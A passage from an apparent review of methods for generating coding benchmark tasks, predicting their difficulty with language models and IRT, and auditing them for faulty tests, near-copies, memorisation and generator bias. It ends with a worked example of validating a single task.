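| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

The reference solution helps most on GSO, where it shows whether making a program faster takes a one-line change or a redesign. The request alone doesn't show this. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests add as much as the solution and the repository together, possibly because they reveal requirements that the issue leaves out.

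On Terminal-Bench, the extra information adds almost nothing, perhaps because the instructions already describe most of the work. The judge's prompt also included the task author's label of easy, medium or hard, which may have made the extra information less necessary.

The sources overlap, so the gain from each depends on the order in which the team added them. On SWE-bench Verified, leaving out any one of the three sources lowers the AUC by at most 0.012. A builder who generates tasks needs a solution and tests anyway, and can give them to the judge with little extra work.

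### Asking a language model for the difficulty

The simplest method is to ask a language model how hard a task is. Most of the detailed evidence from 2026 is about predicting how hard school and language exam questions are for people rather than models.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. They measured how well models' predictions matched the labels on 217 of these questions, using quadratic weighted kappa, which counts confusing easy with hard four times as much as being one level off. GPT-4.1 did best among the language models they prompted, with a kappa of 0.578 and 62% of the labels right. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained on labelled questions, had a kappa of 0.625.

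GPT-4.1's result depended heavily on its randomness setting. With the default, its kappa was only 0.447. The team tried many combinations of models, prompts and settings on the same questions, so the best figure is probably somewhat inflated by chance.

More capable models did worse at judging difficulty. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.197 and labelled 57% of the hard questions easy, 38% medium and only 5% hard. Wang, Jiao and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds every question easy can't predict which ones students will struggle with. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.14 to 0.43 on a slightly different set of questions, but had mixed effects on other models. The researchers advise caution about using such models to write questions for a target difficulty, since the models may not recognize that difficulty.

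The results were weaker on Brazil's national high school exam, which has official IRT difficulties based on students' answers. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten language models to rate 1,031 questions from 1 to 10, using up to eight kinds of prompt. All ten underestimated the difficulty on average. With each model's best prompt, the highest rank correlation with the official difficulties was 0.37. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced smaller errors than any of the models did, but it could not distinguish harder questions from easier ones.

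Adding a constant to all the ratings corrects most of the underestimation but can't improve their order. The questions also lost some information when the researchers translated them into English and replaced pictures with descriptions. Brant and colleagues conclude that language models can serve as calibrated "screeners" but not as authorities on difficulty.

Discrimination is even harder to judge than difficulty. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 42 language models estimated how well 793 questions from Cambridge English reading exams separate strong from weak students. The team tried four prompts per model and compared questions only within the same exam level. The median correlation with the true values was 0.012, and the best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172.

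The same models were more useful as test-takers. Chen, Li and colleagues had them answer the questions, then calculated how strongly success on each question correlated with success on the others at the same level. This measure had a correlation of 0.231 with discrimination among students, which is weak but higher than that of any direct estimate. Most of the signal came from differences between the models, and prompts telling one model to act as a weak or strong student added little.

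### Do these results apply to code?

Having several models answer the questions was an imperfect substitute for students, but it is ordinary calibration for a coding benchmark whose test-takers are language models. The curse of knowledge may also be a smaller problem if the judge is about as capable as the models being tested. A much stronger judge could still underestimate the difficulty of every task.

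The regression by Ge and colleagues also corrects for some of these errors. If the judge grades every solution as one level too simple, the constant in the formula offsets the error. The judge uses the rubric to rate specific features of a task, and the regression estimates their weights from the data, so the judge never has to rate the task's overall difficulty.

Direct estimates for code contain some information. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) had a language model estimate how long people would need for each of 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. These correlations are higher than those on the exams, but Codeforces problems are public, and the model may have seen discussions of them in training.

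Difficulty was harder to predict for longer tasks. When Liu, Gala and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate how long humans would take on SWE-bench Verified tasks, the estimates were too close together to separate short tasks from long ones. On Cybench, the same models got the order roughly right but overestimated the times. BRIDGE did better on both benchmarks, but it had the advantage of using results from models that had attempted the tasks.

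### Choosing which tasks to run

A rough prediction of difficulty is most useful when suitable tasks are rare. Suppose predicted and measured difficulties have a correlation of 0.6 and both follow bell curves, and a builder wants tasks 1.5 standard deviations harder than average. A task predicted to be that hard is about 3.9 times as likely as a random one to have a measured difficulty in a narrow range around that level, so the builder could find a suitable task with about a quarter of the runs. If the builder wants tasks of average difficulty, which are common, a task predicted to fit is only 1.25 times as likely as a random one to do so.

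Only about 0.6% of tasks would get a prediction that high, because an uncertain formula's predictions are mostly close to the average. That is still about 200 of the 32,079 tasks that Badertdinov and colleagues collected. The builder would then run agents on some of these 200 to find out which have the target difficulty. Those runs are also the only way to measure the tasks' discrimination, since Ge and colleagues predict only difficulty.

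A single predicted difficulty also can't show which of two strong models will solve a task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks written by experts, ran seven models five times on each task. The scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, and Claude was ahead on eight of these and GPT-6 Astra on six. In a Rasch model, the abler of the two would have the better chance on all 14. A company choosing between these models for a particular kind of work therefore has to run both.

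Estimating difficulty may not require running every model on every task. BRIDGE had results for only 51% of its model-task pairs. When Liu, Gala and colleagues removed half of those results at random and estimated the difficulties again, the new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. With 70% removed, the correlation was 0.94. BRIDGE's tasks vary so much in difficulty that a few results are often enough to rank them, but a set of tasks with similar difficulties would need more.

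## Does a generated task test what it is meant to test?

A generated task can have the difficulty its builder wanted and still be a bad test, because the difficulty may come from a fault in the task. Suppose a task's true difficulty is 0, but its tests are too strict and reject 40% of correct programs. A model with an ability of 0 then passes 30% of the time instead of 50%, which implies a difficulty of 0.85. A model with an ability of 3 passes 57% of the time instead of 95%, which implies a difficulty of 2.71. So the stronger the models used in calibration, the harder the task looks. Tests that are too weak make the task look easier. If they accept 40% of wrong programs, the model with an ability of 0 passes 70% of the time, which implies a difficulty of −0.85.

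### An audit of 138 tasks

To see how common such faults are, consider Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, who wrote a benchmark of 185 short Python tasks and audited all of them. One author wrote the tasks, and another tried to break them. The auditor attacked the reference solutions, looked for requirements that the descriptions left out, and made up inputs that might get past the tests. The team kept a detailed record for the first 138 tasks:

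| Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests too weak (the auditor found a wrong program that passed) | 59 |
| Tests require something the description doesn't mention | 28 |
| Reference solution fails or contradicts its own tests | 7 |
| Task nearly repeats another | 6 |
| Reference solution has a security flaw | 5 |
| Task is ill-posed or has faulty parallel code | 3 |

Of the 138 tasks, 87 (63%) had at least one fault, and some had several. The team repaired what it could and dropped three tasks.

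They then took programs that seven models had written, under two prompts each, and graded them with the tests from before and after the audit. Of 1,890 results, 170 (9%) changed. 83 passes became failures and 87 failures became passes, so the average score only moved from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models nearly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, so the average alone doesn't show how much the faults affected the results.

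The comparison may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the models wrote their programs from the corrected descriptions. Some programs may have failed the old tests because they followed instructions that contradicted those tests.

Tasks written by people can be defective too. Siddeeq and colleagues note that HumanEval had 18 defects affecting 11% of its tasks, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken. The problem is more pressing for generated tasks, mainly because a program can produce them much faster than anyone can read them.

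### Hidden tests and planted faults

CodeAssay shows each model some of a task's tests and grades it on the others. Of the 1,697 test functions, 799 are public and 898 are hidden. The model can use the public tests to write its program and, if the program fails them, to repair it once. Since it never sees the hidden tests, it can't pass them by writing code that handles only those cases.

Siddeeq and colleagues used mutation testing to check whether the tests are strong enough. A program makes many copies of the reference solution, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. For example, it might change "age is at least 18" to "age is over 18", which only a test with an age of exactly 18 will catch. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test.

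CodeAssay's full test suites caught 3,311 of 4,008 mutants, or 82.6%. The hidden tests alone, which determine the models' scores, caught 74.8%. These results came after the audit had strengthened the tests. The tests run 98.5% of the statements in the reference solutions, so running a line of code is not enough to show that it works.

Some surviving mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test can detect them. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 in steps of 1, it makes no difference whether it stops when the count equals 10 or when the count is 10 or more. Siddeeq and colleagues didn't remove such mutants, so the true mutation scores are somewhat higher than reported.

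Mutation testing can't detect a wrong reference solution, because the mutants are altered copies of that solution. If the solution is wrong and the tests agree with it, the mutation score can still be 100%. Overly strict tests can also get a high score. A test that compares a program's text with the reference solution would catch every mutant, but it would also reject nearly every other correct program. A builder therefore also needs to check that the tests accept correct programs written in different ways.

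### Finding faults from the response matrix

Auditing every task by hand is slow, so it helps to know which tasks to read first. TaskEval used negative discrimination to identify 12 suspect tasks, and eight of them had faulty prompts. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, refined this method and tried it on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, with 114 models. The models chose between given answers, and in some questions picked which of two programs was correct, but they never had to write a program.

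Their method uses an IRT model with four parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of success for a very weak model and d is the chance for a very strong one. If d = 1, the chance of success rises from c to 1 as ability increases. If d = 0, it falls from c to 0, so stronger models give the official answer less often. Land and Bikel fit both curves to the results for each question. The better the d = 0 curve fits relative to the d = 1 curve, the more suspicious the question.

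GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each official answer to the 200 most suspicious questions. It judged 95% of the official answers wrong, excluding questions where the right answer was a matter of opinion. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out barely changed the ranking of suspicious questions.

A coding benchmark builder will rarely have results from 114 models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with fewer, and also tried a simpler method that ranks questions by how often the ten ablest models get them wrong. The table shows the share of the top 100 suspects that were really faulty:

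| Models | Four-parameter method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With a dozen models, a builder can count how often the best models fail instead of fitting an IRT model. Even 71% would make an afternoon of reading worthwhile.

However, the method found only a little over half of the faulty questions. Of the 874 questions it flagged, 81% (about 710) were wrong or debatable, but so were 3% (about 550) of the questions it didn't flag.

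IRT also can't detect faults in questions that every model answers alike. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of these before fitting the curves, then read by hand the 27 that every generative model had got wrong. For code, IRT won't flag a test that no correct program can pass. It won't flag weak tests either, since they let incorrect programs through without making strong models do worse than weak ones. Weak tests were the most common fault in CodeAssay, so a builder who relied on IRT alone would probably miss most of the faults that an audit like CodeAssay's finds.

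Sound questions can be flagged too. The flagged questions included six of the 165 from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that experts wrote and checked. Weak models guessed on these six, while strong models agreed on a plausible wrong answer. TaskEval's filter_integers task may be a similar case in coding, since GPT-3.5 fell into a trap that CodeLlama avoided. Deleting every flagged task would therefore remove some sound tasks that expose mistakes by stronger models.

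### Measuring tasks with the models that selected them

Even if a task is sound, its measured difficulty may be inaccurate because the builder chose the task based on that measurement. HardEval and BenchFill both have this problem, but in different ways.

In HardEval, Tambon and colleagues used five models to find hard tasks, had GPT-4 write similar ones, and measured the difficulty of the new tasks with the same five models. The main concern is that these models may share a weakness that others don't have, in which case the new tasks would be hard only for them. Luck is a smaller concern because the models made fresh attempts at the new tasks.

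The experiment used to validate the labels "hard" and "easy" has the same limitation. The five models made one more attempt at each original HumanEval+ task, using the least random setting. On average, they solved 67% of the tasks labelled easy and 12% of those labelled hard. This shows that the labels are stable for these models, but testing a sixth model would have shown whether the labels apply more widely.

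BenchFill's problem is luck, since Sun and colleagues kept whichever of up to 128 candidates measured closest to the target. Suppose the candidates' true difficulties are centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.036. The best of many candidates will be measured almost exactly on target. Its true difficulty is then uncertain by

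√(0.10² × 0.036² / (0.10² + 0.036²)) = 0.034

which means that it misses the target by 0.027 on average. Sun and colleagues reported an average miss of 0.005. If the candidates had tended to be too easy, by 0.10 on average, the winner would probably be too easy as well, by about 0.01.

Sun and colleagues don't report remeasuring the winners' difficulty. They ran three models on some of the new questions before and after training, but only to see whether the benchmark could detect an improvement. All three were among the 12 models used to calibrate the questions.

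New attempts by the same 12 models would remove the luck but would not show whether the difficulty is right for other models. It is therefore better to use models that played no part in the selection. These models also have to attempt some of the original tasks to place their abilities on the old scale.

A similar problem affects AutoCodeBench-Lite, a smaller version of AutoCodeBench. To make differences between models clearer, Chou and colleagues kept 1,586 problems that at least two of their tested models had solved, starting with those the fewest had solved. They then reported the same models' scores on this selection. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 52.4% to 64.5%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model, stayed at about 10%. The wider gap may well be real, since the selection dropped problems that all or none of the models could solve, but measuring how much of it is real requires testing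 models that weren't used to make the selection.

### Near-copies of old tasks

The safest way to produce a task of a given difficulty is to change an existing one very little. HardEval mostly did this, as Tambon and colleagues acknowledge. Some of BenchFill's questions are also close to their originals, although the prompt told the language model not to copy the original's wording, numbers or answer. One original question is how many white rooks fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard with six black rooks, if each rook may attack only rooks of the other colour. The new question has a 9 × 9 board and seven black rooks, and its measured difficulty is 0.886, compared with 0.864 for the original. Another new question differs from its original mainly in having log n − 1 in place of log n − 3.

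Near-copies also break IRT's assumption of independent results, because a model that solves the original will probably solve the copy too, whatever its general ability. If the results on m similar tasks still have a correlation of ρ with each other after allowing for ability, they are worth only about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With ρ = 0.8, an original and its copy are worth 1.1 tasks, and an original with four copies is worth 1.2. The copies would fill gaps in the difficulty scale on paper without adding much to what the benchmark can measure.

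Memorisation makes this worse. If the original task and its solution were in a model's training data, the model may only need to adapt the memorised solution, which generating new tasks was supposed to prevent. To measure how much the originals help, a builder could train one copy of a small model on the original tasks and another on unrelated tasks of the same difficulty. If the first copy does much better on the new tasks, those tasks are too close to the originals.

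An easier check is to compare the texts. Siddeeq and colleagues compared every CodeAssay task with all 1,138 tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, using a score from 0 to 1. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts, so two 100-character texts with 70 matching characters score 0.70. The team had set 0.70 as the limit in advance, and the highest scores were 0.48 for descriptions and 0.64 for solutions. A check like this would probably catch the rook question. But as Siddeeq and colleagues point out, it wouldn't catch a task that has a different story but needs the same program.

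Faulty tasks can also help to detect memorisation, because a model has little chance of matching a wrong answer unless it has seen that answer or shares the bias that produced it. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to judge answers, agreed with 78% of the answers their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them, but they couldn't examine the data. A builder could keep a few broken coding tasks, exclude them from the score, and use them to check for memorisation.

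### Tasks that suit their generator

A language model that writes tasks may favour itself or related models, for example by describing problems in a way that similar models understand best. Chou and colleagues were concerned about this because DeepSeek models both wrote and filtered AutoCodeBench's problems. They hoped any biases would partly cancel out, since a weaker DeepSeek model removes the problems it solves easily.

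They followed five models' scores on a sample of 3,600 problems through the process:

| Model | All problems | Easy ones removed | Faulty ones removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the problems, started slightly ahead of o3 and ended 3.3 points behind. Removing the easy problems lowered the two DeepSeek models' scores slightly more than Gemini's or o3's, as one would expect if the weaker DeepSeek model finds the same problems easy as they do. Removing the faulty problems raised DeepSeek-R1's score most, by 7.5 points, but Gemini and o3 gained about 7 points each, so if R1 favoured itself when it chose what to remove, the effect was small.

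Chou and colleagues conclude that their process may favour DeepSeek models, but only minimally. The table supports this for the two filters, but not for the writing of the problems. DeepSeek-V3 had already written all of them by the stage the first column reports, so the figures don't show how V3 would have scored on problems by another author.

A better test would use two generators from different developers and run both families of models on both sets of tasks. Here is an invented result:

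| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written by A | 60% | 55% |
| Tasks written by B | 52% | 57% |

Model A leads by 5 points on its own tasks and trails by 5 on Model B's, so each model has an advantage of about 5 points on the tasks it wrote. This holds even if one model writes harder tasks, because harder tasks lower both models' scores. The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of tasks from several models and, if possible, to leave those models out of the ranking.

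Other builders did not use the model that generated the tasks to measure their difficulty. HardEval left out GPT-4, and MiniMax-M2.7 was not one of the 12 models that calibrated BenchFill's questions. A model related to the generator could still have an advantage. GPT-3.5, from the same developer as GPT-4, did best on the HardEval tasks. But Tambon and colleagues report that the models ranked in the same order on the original benchmarks, so there is no sign that GPT-4's wording changed the ranking.

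### The same difficulty but a different skill

A task that needs a clever algorithm can be as difficult as one with a long list of simple rules. An IRT model places both at the same point on its scale, so a method that targets only difficulty will produce whichever kind is easier to generate. HardEval added constraints and BuggyMLE added bugs, so both probably favour tasks that reward thoroughness over insight.

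*SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) similarly criticizes planted bugs in repository tasks, because most generators change only a single function or file. In real projects, many failures come from a changed setting or from conflicting assumptions in two parts of the program, and the symptom may appear far from the cause. The team's own generator therefore plants bugs that involve several parts of a project. It also writes the issue report as a user might, describing the symptoms and how to reproduce them without hinting at the cause.

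This is a reasonable argument, but the Qianfan Team gives it as a reason for the design and doesn't support it with a measurement. The results from SWE-at-Scale suggest that planted bugs test something slightly different from human-written tasks. Of the four models its developers tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first on the planted bugs but third on SWE-bench Verified, even though the bugs were in the same files as the human-written tasks, but four models are too few to say much more.

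Builders can check whether generated tasks test a different skill by comparing how models rank on them with how the same models rank on an outside standard. Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison for another purpose. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they chose a subset with an even spread of difficulties and compared the ranking of 12 models on it with their ranking on the other seven benchmarks. The average correlation rose from 0.890 for the full benchmarks to 0.930 for these subsets, compared with 0.895 for random subsets. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math. A builder could make the same comparison for generated coding tasks by holding back a set of tasks from real projects. If the generated tasks rank models of similar ability quite differently from real tasks of the same difficulty, they are testing something else.

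Fixed benchmarks have this problem as well. CodeAssay includes only tasks that have a short, self-contained solution and that a computer can check without outside services, and its solutions average 20 lines. These limits make grading reliable but leave out much of what programmers do. A program's quality also depends on more than passing the tests. On the 120 tasks that every model solved under both prompts, no model was best on all the other properties the team measured, such as style and complexity.

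### Checking one task from start to finish

Suppose a builder wants a task with a difficulty of 1.0. The search starts from an existing task, in which a function merges overlapping bookings from a list for one meeting room. A language model writes a harder version with several rooms, where the function must also merge bookings in the same room that are "within 15 minutes of each other". The search measures the new task's difficulty as 1.0.

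The first step is to check the reference solution. A second programmer writes a solution from the description alone, and a computer runs both programs on 10,000 random lists of bookings. Their outputs differ whenever the gap between two bookings is exactly 15 minutes. The builder decides that such bookings should be merged, and changes the description to say so. This step can reveal ambiguities that the two programmers resolve differently and mistakes that only one of them makes, but not a mistake that both make.

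The builder next checks the tests with a mutation tool, which makes 40 altered copies of the solution. The tests catch 33. Someone reads the other seven and finds that three behave just like the original. The remaining four reveal untested cases, including a gap of exactly 15 minutes, so the builder adds tests that catch them. The tests now detect small errors in this solution, but they may still reject other correct solutions.

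For each test, a reviewer looks for the sentence in the description that requires the expected result. One test expects the rooms in alphabetical order, which the description never mentions, so the builder removes that requirement. The reviewer also runs the tests on a few correct programs that use different methods. A human reviewer may still overlook something that seems too obvious to state.

After these changes, the old measurement no longer applies, because it came from a different version of the task. The builder now runs eight models that played no part in the search, from developers other than the generator's. Their abilities are known from the original benchmark, and each makes ten attempts at both the original task and the new one:

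| Ability | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes on the original | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Successes on the new task | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The models succeeded on 32 of 80 attempts at the new task. In the Rasch model, this gives a difficulty of 1.28, with a standard error of 0.26 and a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.8. This is consistent with the target of 1.0, but also with a difficulty as high as 1.7. If the task has to fill a narrow gap in difficulty, the builder needs more attempts, and four times as many would halve the standard error. The interval accounts only for random variation between attempts, so a different group of models might give a result outside it.

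In the same results, stronger models tended to do better on the new task. The correlation between ability and the number of successes is 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.96, so the builder can be fairly confident that discrimination is positive, but not that it is high. This doesn't prove that the task is sound, because weak tests can also produce a positive correlation. A negative correlation would have been a reason to read the task again.

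The last step is to compare the new task with the original. The original has a difficulty of about 0, so the new task is harder. For each task, the builder takes each model's actual number of successes and subtracts the number that the Rasch model predicts from that model's ability. For example, the model with an ability of 0 got about two fewer successes than predicted on each task, and the one with an ability of 0.5 got about two more on each. Across all eight models, the differences on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.79 (with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.96). According to the formula for near-copies, the two tasks together provide about as much information as 1.1 independent tasks.

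The builder should therefore use the new task instead of the original, or put the two in different versions of the test. The correlation can't show whether the models remember the original or are just good or bad at merging time intervals. These steps also can't show that a model that merges bookings correctly would be useful on a real booking system. The builder would have to test that by running the same models on issues from such a system.
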